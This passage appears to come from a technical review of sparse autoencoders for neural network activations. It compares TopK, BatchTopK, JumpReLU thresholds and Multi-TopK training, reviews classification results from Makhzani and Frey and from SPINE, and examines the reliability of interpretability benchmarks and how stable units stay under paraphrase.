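loss = (1/|J|) Σ ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖², summed over all j in J

Here x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the j largest activations, and J is a set of values of j up to a maximum K, for example every whole number from 1 to 128. The program ranks the activations once and adds their contributions one at a time, so it gets every reconstruction in one pass. The paper cites OpenAI for TopK but does not mention Multi-TopK, although the two losses are similar.

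Balagansky and colleagues trained such a model, HierarchicalTopK, on activations from Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 units and K = 128. At every sparsity level up to 128, it reconstructed at least as well as TopK and BatchTopK models trained separately for k = 32, 64 and 128. In OpenAI's experiments, by contrast, training for several values of k made reconstruction slightly worse. The two studies used different losses and language models, so their results don't show which method sacrifices less reconstruction quality.

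Measuring the error at only every eighth value worked equally well. Measuring it at every 64th value made reconstruction clearly worse below 128 active units but better above 128. The extra terms added little time, with a training step taking 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for a TopK version with the same software improvements.

An ordinary BatchTopK model also worked with a larger k′. The one trained at k = 128 kept improving as the number of active units rose from 128 to 512. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this to the varying number of active units per token during BatchTopK training.

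A penalty can also make a model less dependent on its training k. *Beyond the Hard Budget* tests one on autoencoders for image models, applying it to the activations before TopK selection and only to units that are selected at least once in the batch. The penalty is the sum of a code's activations divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. The square of this ratio estimates how many units carry most of the activity. It is 2 for the activations (3, 3, 0, 0) and 3 for (3, 1, 1, 1), although both add up to 6. Doubling all the activations doesn't change the ratio, so the model cannot lower the penalty by shrinking them all.

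The penalty concentrates the activity in fewer units, and reconstruction then depends less on the value of k used after training. The penalty also tended to increase the number of dead units. In one comparison that used the image model SigLIP2 and k = 64, there were 254 dead units out of 8,192 with the penalty and 140 without it.

### From a ranking to a fixed threshold

Instead of changing k, one can replace the ranking with a fixed threshold and keep every activation above it. For the pre-activations 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and −1.2, any threshold between 0.4 and 2.6 selects the same units as TopK with k = 2. If the input and all its pre-activations were halved, that range would become 0.2 to 1.3. A fixed threshold of 2 would therefore keep two units for the original input and none for the halved one.

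In 2013, Makhzani and Frey had already relied on the connection between top-k selection and thresholding when they suggested adjusting ReLU thresholds for each input instead of sorting. Gao and colleagues explicitly state that, without a separate encoder bias, a TopK autoencoder is a JumpReLU autoencoder whose threshold is set for each example so that exactly k units are active.

The result is closer to a JumpReLU than to an ordinary ReLU, because the k-sparse autoencoder keeps the full values of the activations it selects. With a threshold of 2, JumpReLU leaves 3.0 and 2.6 unchanged, whereas a ReLU subtracts the threshold and returns 1.0 and 0.6.

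Gao and colleagues replaced TopK with a fixed threshold after training and compared the two rules at the same average number of active units. With fewer active units than in training, the two rules gave the same error. With more, the fixed threshold did worse. Training with Multi-TopK almost removed this difference, so one trained model can use either a fixed or a variable number of units per token.

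### Why BatchTopK needs a threshold

BatchTopK's cutoff depends on which tokens happen to be in the same batch. Input C from the earlier table of sixteen activations has the values 3, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.2. With k = 1, its code changes with its company:

| Inputs in the batch | Smallest activation kept | Active units for input C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 6 | None |
| C and D | 2.5 | Units 1 and 2 |
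| C alone | 3 | Unit 1 |

BatchTopK is identical to TopK when the batch contains a single token, so running a trained model on one token at a time would make it keep k latents for every token, instead of the varying number it learned to use.

Bussmann and colleagues avoid both problems by estimating one threshold for the whole autoencoder:

θ = E_X[min{zᵢⱼ(X) : zᵢⱼ(X) > 0}]

Here zᵢⱼ(X) is the activation of unit j on token i after BatchTopK has made its selection in batch X. The minimum is the smallest activation kept in that batch, and E_X is the average over several batches. If the smallest kept activations in three batches are 6, 1.5 and 0.9, θ is 2.8. From then on the model uses JumpReLU with this threshold, and input C always activates only unit 1.

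The fixed threshold no longer guarantees an average of k active units. If a collection of texts produces larger activations than the batches used to estimate θ, more units will be active, whereas BatchTopK would have raised its cutoff to keep the average at k. A change of rule between training and evaluation may also explain why Stępień and colleagues' BatchTopK models averaged slightly fewer active units than their targets.

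Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, estimate the threshold from statistics collected during training. They call the thresholded form "equivalent" to BatchTopK, but the two rules make the same selection only if no activation lies between θ and that batch's cutoff. With a threshold of 2.8, the batch of inputs A to D would keep five activations instead of four, because 9, 8, 7, 6 and input C's value of 3 all exceed the threshold.

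Using a single threshold for all units can also leave some active too often and others too rarely. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares BatchTopK with JumpReLU, which has a threshold for each unit. BatchTopK's threshold was much higher than JumpReLU's and fell as the number of active units rose, while JumpReLU's thresholds rose and became more varied. The paper suggests that separate thresholds help JumpReLU handle many active units.

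*MetaSAEs* (2026) gives each unit of a BatchTopK model its own threshold after training. The paper counts how often pairs of units are active on the same token, and these counts would be hard to reproduce if they depended on which tokens shared a batch. It uses 5 million tokens to set each threshold so that the unit is active about as often as under BatchTopK, though the unit may still be active on different tokens under the two rules. FC-WTA's batch selection also approximates per-unit thresholds, but it gives every unit the same activation rate.

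### How much the change of rule matters

Balagansky and colleagues measured how changing the selection rule affects reconstruction. They trained TopK and BatchTopK models with 64 active units, and evaluated each with TopK and with a fixed threshold that gave 64 active units on average. For the TopK model, the threshold lowered the explained variance from 0.8577 to 0.8511, so the unexplained share grew by about 5%. For the BatchTopK model, explained variance was only 0.0013 higher with the threshold than with TopK. HierarchicalTopK scored almost the same under both rules.

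They consider these differences insignificant, which is reasonable for reconstruction. However, explained variance does not measure how often the two rules activate the same units, and different sets of units can reconstruct an input equally well.

Lowering k after training had a clearer effect on individual units. Balagansky and colleagues took models trained at k = 128 and counted the units active on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens at k = 128, 64 and 32. All designs had similar numbers of these almost dead units at k = 128, but as k fell, TopK and BatchTopK gained many more of them than HierarchicalTopK did. A researcher who had described a unit from its activity at k = 128 would find hardly any tokens that activate it at k = 32 if it had become almost dead.

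### What an active unit means under each rule

A classifier can adapt to a softer code because it is trained on that code. Someone interpreting single units can't adjust in this way, so they need to know which rule produced the activity. For example, suppose a unit has the value 2.6 on one token, where another unit has 3.0, and 1.0 on a second token, where all other units are lower. TopK with k = 1 makes the unit active only on the second token, while a fixed threshold of 2 makes it active only on the first.

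A unit with a high pre-activation may still be inactive under TopK if at least k other units have higher ones. With a fixed threshold, a unit's activity depends only on its own pre-activation, so monitoring a single unit takes little computation. On GPT-2 Small, checking one unit against a threshold takes 768 multiplications, while TopK requires the pre-activations of all units.

The rule matters over longer stretches of text in the model that Luo and colleagues propose. Each unit there has a state h that carries over from one token to the next:

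h(t) = λh(t − 1) + (1 − λ)a(t)

The activation a(t) is the unit's value after selection, and λ is a learned number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.99, about 37% of an activation's contribution remains after 100 tokens, so a unit that barely passes the threshold still affects later reconstructions.

Descriptions and measurements of units are easiest to compare when both use the selection rule that will apply in practice. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares versions of GPT-2 Small with and without adversarial training. It reports the autoencoders' reconstruction errors with the inference threshold in place, so they reflect the codes that the autoencoders produce after training.

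## What the experiments measured, from digit classification to interpretability

### Frozen features on digits and toys

Makhzani and Frey tested the k-sparse autoencoder on two image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and they set aside 10,000 of the training images for choosing settings. NORB has 24,300 training and 24,300 test images of 50 toys in five classes, such as trucks and four-legged animals. They classified the images using logistic regression on the frozen hidden activations. Every network had 1,000 hidden units for MNIST and 4,000 for NORB.

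The comparison models were a restricted Boltzmann machine and autoencoders trained with half of their hidden units randomly removed (dropout), 20% of their input values randomly removed (denoising), or both.

| Input to the classifier | Error on digits | Error on toys |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 7.20% | 23% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1.81% | 10.6% |
| Dropout autoencoder | 1.80% | 10.1% |
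| Denoising autoencoder | 1.95% | 9.5% |
| Dropout and denoising combined | 1.60% | Not listed |
| k-sparse, highest k | 1.54% (k = 40) | 10.4% (k = 200) |
| k-sparse, middle k | 1.35% (k = 25) | 8.6% (k = 150) |
| k-sparse, lowest k | 2.10% (k = 10) | 9.5% (k = 75) |

On digits, the best k-sparse network made 135 errors and the best alternative made 160. If the two counts were independent, they would typically differ by about 17 through chance alone, so a lead of 25 is suggestive but not decisive. On toys, the lead was about 220 errors, far more than chance would produce if the errors on different images were independent. They probably aren't, because the test images show at most 50 toys, each hundreds of times on average.

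The choice of k mattered as much as the choice of method. At k = 10, the k-sparse network did worse on digits than every other trained network, and at k = 200 it did worse on toys than both the dropout and the denoising autoencoders. These results are for the softened code, which has αk active units.

Makhzani and Frey attribute the effect of k to the size of the learned features, which they judged by eye. As k fell, the features learned from digits grew from small local marks to strokes and then to shapes too large to serve as parts. Those learned from images of toys also became less local. They argue that a linear classifier cannot combine very local features well, although such features may still be a good starting point for a deep network. On patches of small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, an autoencoder with 1,000 units and k = 50 learned localised edge detectors.

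The error rates fit this explanation, since the middle value of k was best on both sets of images. They do not test it directly, because changing k also changes how many active units the classifier can use. Makhzani and Frey did not measure stroke length or ask independent observers to judge the strokes.

### Networks trained further with labels

The learned weights can also initialize a network that is then trained with labels, a step called fine-tuning. For the deep version, Makhzani and Frey trained a second k-sparse autoencoder on the codes of the first. They then trained a classifier on top, then the second layer and the classifier together, and finally all layers at once.

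| Starting weights | Error on digits | Error on toys |
|---|---|---|
| No training without labels | 1.60% | 12.7% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 1.20% | 7.9% |
| Dropout autoencoder | 1.05% | 8.2% |
| k-sparse autoencoder | 1.08% | 7.8% |
| Deep dropout autoencoder | 0.85% | 7.0% |
| Deep k-sparse autoencoder | 0.97% | 7.4% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the k-sparse advantage. The shallow networks had similar error rates, and the deep dropout autoencoder beat the deep k-sparse one on both tasks. On the images of toys, a third-order restricted Boltzmann machine did better than both, with an error of 6.5%. The paper's claim to outperform dropout therefore holds for frozen features but not for the best fine-tuned networks.

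These comparisons do not isolate the value of the starting weights, because each network kept its own regularization method during fine-tuning. The dropout networks still dropped random units, and the k-sparse networks still kept only αk units active. Dropout may have been the better regularizer for training with labels.

### Results of the winner-take-all autoencoders

In their second paper, Makhzani and Frey trained linear support vector machines on frozen features. FC-WTA, the fully connected design, used 2,000 units and a lifetime rate of 5%, and had an error of 1.20% on digits. Stacking a second FC-WTA autoencoder on the first lowered the error to 1.11%. A deep Boltzmann machine, another multilayer network, had an error of 0.95%.

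"Winner-Take-All Autoencoders" compares FC-WTA's 1.20% error with the k-sparse autoencoder's 1.35% and attributes the improvement to the lifetime rule, which avoids dead units and so allows larger networks. The difference is 15 images. FC-WTA also had twice as many units and a different classifier, so the experiment does not show how much the rule contributed. In a closer comparison, adding the lifetime rule to a restricted Boltzmann machine reduced the error from 1.60% to 1.38%.

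CONV-WTA, the convolutional design, did better on digits because it could use the same filter at every position. Its error was 1.02% with 16 feature maps, 0.64% with 128, and 0.48% after adding a second layer with 2,048 maps. Scattering networks and convolutional kernel networks, two other ways of obtaining image features, had errors of 0.43% and 0.39%.

The stacked CONV-WTA network's results were strongest when labels were scarce. In these tests, Makhzani and Frey trained its features on all 60,000 images without labels and gave the classifier only some of the labels.

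| Labelled digits | Supervised convolutional network | Convolutional kernel network | Scattering network | CONV-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.18% | 4.15% | 4.70% | 3.47% |
| 1,000 | 3.21% | 2.05% | 2.30% | 1.92% |
| 10,000 | 0.85% | 0.88% | 0.88% | 0.91% |
| 60,000 | 0.53% | 0.39% | 0.43% | 0.48% |

The supervised network was trained only on the labelled images, so its poor result with 300 labels comes from having fewer images as well as fewer labels. With 10,000 or more labels, CONV-WTA did no better than the best of the other methods.

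A stacked CONV-WTA network classified 93.1% of house-number photographs correctly using about 600,000 labels, compared with 90.6% for a convolutional method based on k-means and 97.5% for a supervised network. With 1,000 labels, it reached 76.2%, compared with 63.9% for a deep variational autoencoder, which was at a disadvantage on images because it was not convolutional.

CIFAR-10 was harder, and several rivals did better there:

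| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| k-means, 64 maps | 62.3% |
| CONV-WTA, 64 maps | 68.9% |
| k-means, 256 maps | 70.2% |
| CONV-WTA, 256 maps | 72.3% |
| k-means, 4,000 maps | 79.6% |
| Stacked CONV-WTA, three layers | 80.1% |
| Deep k-means | 82.0% |
| Exemplar CNN | 82.0% |
| NOMP, a sparse coding method | 82.9% |
| Supervised maxout network | 88.3% |

CONV-WTA beat k-means by 6.6 points when both used 64 maps, but by only 2.1 points when both used 256. A single layer of k-means with 4,000 maps nearly matched the three-layer CONV-WTA network. Makhzani and Frey point out that Exemplar CNN relied on heavily altered copies of the training images and that NOMP averaged seven models, whereas their network did neither. Both of their papers report one result per model and no variation between training runs.

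### SPINE and the judgement of human readers

A classifier's error rate does not show whether a person could say what a single unit responds to. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) tested this with people in *SPINE*. They trained autoencoders with 1,000 units on 15,000 word vectors from GloVe and word2vec, two sets of embeddings that represent each word with 300 numbers. The autoencoders gave each word a new sparse code.

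They call their model a k-sparse autoencoder, but it does not select the k largest values. They take the term from Andrew Ng's lecture notes of 2011, which use a penalty on each unit's average activation. SPINE has an activation function that limits values to the range from 0 to 1, and its loss adds two penalties to the reconstruction error:

average sparsity: Σₕ max(0, ρₕ − ρ*)²

partial sparsity: Σₕ zₕ(1 − zₕ), averaged over all words

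Here zₕ is the activation of unit h, ρₕ is its average over all words, and ρ* is the target average, 0.15 in the experiments. The second penalty pushes activations towards 0 or 1. For example, a unit with activation 0.5 on each of four words has the same average as one with activations 1, 1, 0 and 0, but the first adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the partial sparsity sum and the second adds nothing.

Subramanian and colleagues cite Makhzani and Frey's objection that an average does not guarantee a sparse code for each input, and they present the new penalty as a remedy. The remedy is incomplete because code B from the first section, in which all four units are active on the same input, incurs neither penalty at a target of 0.25.

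For the human test, they sampled 300 units from each sparse model. For each unit, they took the four words with the highest activations and added an intruder, a word that ranked in the lower half for that unit but near the top for another. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each tried to pick out the intruder, and the majority answer counted. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The sparse coding method in the table uses an L1 penalty and also produces 1,000 values per word.

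| | Intruder found, GloVe | Intruder found, word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 22.97% | 26.08% |
| Sparse coding | 28.18% | 41.75% |
| SPINE | 68.35% | 74.83% |

All three workers agreed on nearly half of the SPINE questions, compared with between 18% and 28% for the other methods. However, the tuning favoured SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of how well a unit's top words belong together. For sparse coding, they used the recommended settings, which its developers had tuned on a word similarity task.

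In the SPINE experiments, more coherent units came with a higher reconstruction error, so the researchers set an upper limit on the error and chose the most coherent model below it. Across seven language tasks, the SPINE codes beat the original GloVe vectors on six and the original word2vec vectors on three. The study is good evidence that people can interpret sparse, non-negative units more easily than the entries of a dense embedding, but it does not test the top-k rule.

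### Reconstruction error in OpenAI's experiments

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with an ordinary ReLU autoencoder and with two designs that others had proposed to remedy shrinkage, ProLU and the Gated autoencoder. ProLU works like JumpReLU. In a Gated autoencoder, one part of the encoder determines whether a unit is active and another computes its value.

With 32,768 units and the same L0, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU and was comparable to Gated. With L0 fixed at 128, TopK's lead over ReLU grew with dictionary size. Gao and colleagues also put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 Small, using autoencoders with 131,072 units. TopK damaged the language model's predictions less than the other designs did, both at the same L0 and at the same reconstruction error.

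Barez and colleagues rank the designs differently in their survey. They write that Gated and learned-threshold autoencoders usually reconstruct better and suit projects with time for tuning, while TopK suits tight budgets. They conclude that no single variant is best in all situations. BatchTopK had lower error than TopK in one comparison and nearly tied with it in another, which also makes it hard to name a winner.

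Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 activations, with m for the number of units:

L(m, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k · ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Always predicting the average activation gives an error of 1. At k = 32, the formula gives 0.42 for 131,072 units and 0.30 for 16 million. The second term does not depend on m and equals 0.20 at k = 32, so under this fit even an unlimited dictionary would leave a fifth of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the activations may be unstructured noise, which no dictionary can represent efficiently.

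The estimated damage to predictions also depends heavily on the measure. Compared with a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros, the 16-million-unit autoencoder recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. Gao and colleagues consider this baseline too easy. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 with reconstructed activations predicts text as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

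### Explanations, probes and ablations

To measure how easily a unit's activity can be explained, Gao and colleagues used an automatic method called Neuron to Graph. It takes up to 16 random passages that activate the unit and cuts each to the shortest ending that still activates it. It then checks which tokens it can replace with a wildcard. The resulting set of short token patterns is the explanation.

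Recall and precision measure how well an explanation fits. Recall is the share of the unit's actual activations that the patterns predict, and precision is the share of predicted activations that really occur. Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicts activity on every "stop" has perfect recall but poor precision, and an earlier scoring method would have rated it highly.

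TopK explanations had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU explanations at a similar L0, and more than 0.9 times the precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK units have fewer spurious activations. For example, suppose a ReLU unit is active on 100 tokens, and 50 fit a pattern while the other 50 are faint responses to unrelated text. The pattern's recall is 50%. If TopK sets 30 of the faint responses to zero, recall rises to 50 out of 70, or 71%. The explanation method can only express simple token patterns, so a unit for an abstract theme would score badly even if a person could name the theme immediately.

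Their test for known features fitted a small classifier to each unit for each of 61 classification tasks and counted only the best unit per task. TopK units generally did better than ReLU units. In a third test, they set one unit at a time to zero and measured how many of the language model's output values changed over 16 token positions. Removing a unit of a TopK autoencoder affected the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the outputs, while removing a single entry of the residual stream affected 60%.

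The best k depends on the measure. As k rises, token-pattern explanations get worse, but the known features become easier to find and removing a unit affects fewer outputs. These trends reverse at k = 512, close to the 768 entries of GPT-2 Small's vectors, because many units are active on a large share of tokens.

Gao and colleagues describe the classification measure as quite noisy and report that many random activations of their units, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have one clear meaning.

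### Why lower error does not show better features

Any dictionary that can reconstruct each activation accurately from a few directions scores well on reconstruction error, even if it merges concepts. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "animal" and (0, 1) for "dog". Every text about dogs is also about animals, so the data consist of (1, 0) for other animals and (1, 1) for dogs.

With k = 1, the two true directions cannot reproduce (1, 1), and the squared error on dogs is 1. A dictionary with the atoms (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) reproduces both inputs exactly with one unit each, but it has no atom for "dog" alone, and its "animal" unit is inactive on dogs. At k = 2, the true directions also reach zero error. Setting k below the number of concepts present can therefore favor the wrong features. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that an autoencoder with an incorrect L0 learns incorrect features.

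Comparing dictionaries of different sizes raises a related problem. Gao and colleagues note that a larger dictionary can reach a lower error more easily because it has more atoms to choose from for every input, so they do not consider the comparison fair.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used artificial data to measure directly how L0 affects features. The data contain 16,384 known feature directions, many arranged in trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is. He trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 units each, using five designs at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. The designs included BatchTopK but not TopK with a fixed count per input.

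He scored them in two ways. The first pairs each atom with a true direction and averages how closely the pairs align. The second checks whether a unit is active on the same inputs as its best-matching feature. Alignment stayed high at large values of L0, but for most designs the agreement in activity peaked at a particular L0 and then declined. Too many active units can make the code less accurate even when the atoms point in roughly the right directions.

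### How reliable the interpretability tests are

For a real language model nobody knows the true features, so researchers rely on indirect tests. SAEBench, a collection of such tests from 2025, has become the de facto standard according to Chanin. He examined six of its measures:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier that may use only a few units, on five datasets.
- The sae-probes version does the same on 113 datasets and tunes each classifier more carefully.
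- Automated interpretation has one language model describe a unit and another predict from the description where the unit will be active.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for instance with only male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the units linked to it.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the units linked to one class and checks whether a classifier for that class suffers more than classifiers for other classes.
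- RAVEL changes one attribute of an entity through the units and checks that other attributes stay the same.

Chanin measured the noise by running each test five times on the same autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the test's random seed. He used the spread to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
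|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 units | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 unit | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 units removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 units removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 units, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the average score, so a single run is weak evidence of which of two autoencoders is better.

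A test with low noise can still give the same wrong answer every time, so Chanin built versions of three tests for the artificial data. Sparse probing scores rose with the alignment between atoms and true directions. For example, the rank correlation for single features was 0.76 when the classifier could use four units. TPP at its usual setting had a correlation of −0.03. SCR gave a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

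With 16 units per classifier, even the better test no longer distinguished between good models. Nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 on single features, although their alignment with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also tracked the scores while training BatchTopK autoencoders and Matryoshka autoencoders, in which smaller dictionaries nested within the full one must also reconstruct the input. With 500 units removed, the SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better.

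He then compared four Matryoshka variants, each trained from three random starts. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction rather than interpretability. On several other measures, a different variant scored best with each random start. These results weaken claims that a new selection rule gives better features when those claims rest on small differences in one run. They matter less for large effects, such as OpenAI's 1.5-fold difference in recall, which came from a different test.

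### Different seeds and simpler methods

Chanin also cites Paulo and Belrose (2025), who trained the same autoencoder on the same data with different random seeds and found that only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. This does not contradict the average similarity of 0.813 that Nelson and colleagues found between two TopK runs, because average similarity is a different measure from the share of common features.

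If most features depend on the seed, a list of units cannot cover everything a language model represents, but it may still be useful. One run might divide a concept into "dogs" and "cats" and another might divide the same concept into "pets" and "wild animals", and both divisions could help a researcher.

Other studies that Chanin reviews compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods:

- Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers using the autoencoder's units did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when data were scarce or labels unreliable.
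- Wu and colleagues (2025) found that steering a language model through such units worked less well than prompting it.
- Korznikov and colleagues (2026) reported that autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on automated interpretation, sparse probing and causal editing.

This classification result is the opposite of the one from 2013, when the k-sparse code cut digit classification error from 7.20% with raw pixels to 1.35%. Much of the difference comes from the inputs. Raw pixels are hard for a linear classifier to use, so almost any learned features help. A language model's activations already come from many trained layers, and an autoencoder that reconstructs them imperfectly can lose information that a classifier needs.

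### Units that drop out after a paraphrase

When two units have nearly equal values at the TopK cutoff, a tiny change in the input can swap their ranks. A paraphrase of the input can therefore make a unit inactive even if the unit's value hardly changes.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of loss occurs. They define a unit's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on a paraphrase, given that it is active on the original text. On layer 8 of GPT-2, they trained TopK autoencoders with 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 units and k = 32, 64 or 128, using three seeds for each combination. The table gives averages over the three dictionary sizes for rare units, which they define as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

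| | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of rare units | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Inputs with a gap below 0.01 at the cutoff | 10% | 27% | 54% |

The gap in the second row is the difference between the k-th largest value and the next one. Dictionary size made little difference to sensitivity, which averaged 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from the smallest dictionary to the largest. Reconstruction improved while sensitivity fell, with the error in the largest dictionary dropping from 1.35 to 0.89 between k = 32 and k = 128. Common units stayed active on paraphrases in more than 95% of cases, from the smallest dictionary and k to the largest.

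Units with values closer to the cutoff were more likely to become inactive on the paraphrase. Of those closest to the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest away. One rare unit ranked 128th on the original sentence, only 0.022 above the cutoff, and fell to 155th on the paraphrase.

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, found an even narrower gap in a one-layer language model. With 2,048 units and k = 256, the median difference between the 256th and 257th values was 0.0001. They also trained models that add random noise before selection. In these models, the sets of units selected in two passes over the same token had an overlap of only 0.109, where 1 means identical sets and random choice would give 0.067. The noise was at least 80 times the gap, so the experiment shows how fragile the ranking can be, but not how much an ordinary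 paraphrase disturbs it.

Displacement by other units cannot explain every loss that Huang and colleagues counted. Their encoder applies a ReLU after selection, and they report that the k-th largest value is often negative when k is large. When that value is negative for a paraphrase, every unit with a positive value is already in the top k, so a unit drops out only because its own value has fallen to zero or below. The main sensitivity figures include both kinds of loss.

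The result is also limited because they averaged the activations of all tokens in a text and gave this average to the autoencoder, which had learned to reconstruct individual tokens. Sensitivity might differ on single tokens, which most interpretability work uses. Training was also short, at 10 million tokens. Rare units were more sensitive after 200,000 and one million tokens than after 10 million, so it is unclear where their sensitivity would settle after a billion.

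As a repair, Huang and colleagues add a term to the training loss that compares each unit active on the original with the units ranked just below the cutoff on the paraphrase:

loss term = λ · max(0, γ − (aᵢ − B))

Here aᵢ is the unit's value on the paraphrase, B is a kind of average of those competitors' values, and γ is the desired lead. The term is zero once the unit has that lead. On texts not used to choose the settings, adding the term raised the sensitivity of rare units from 0.467 to 0.555, while the reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888.

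Widening the gap at the cutoff for all inputs halved the share of inputs with a narrow gap, but it lowered sensitivity on the tuning texts from a baseline of 0.585 to 0.428 and roughly quadrupled the reconstruction error. The successful repair left the share of narrow gaps unchanged. A narrow gap is therefore a warning sign, but widening it does not by itself keep the right units active.

The repair helped less on other language models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it raised sensitivity from 0.929 to 0.946, and on Gemma 2 9B sensitivity fell from 0.647 to 0.639, a change about as large as the variation between seeds. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the units that drop out represent concepts a person would recognise, and whether keeping them active makes an autoencoder more useful for interpretability.
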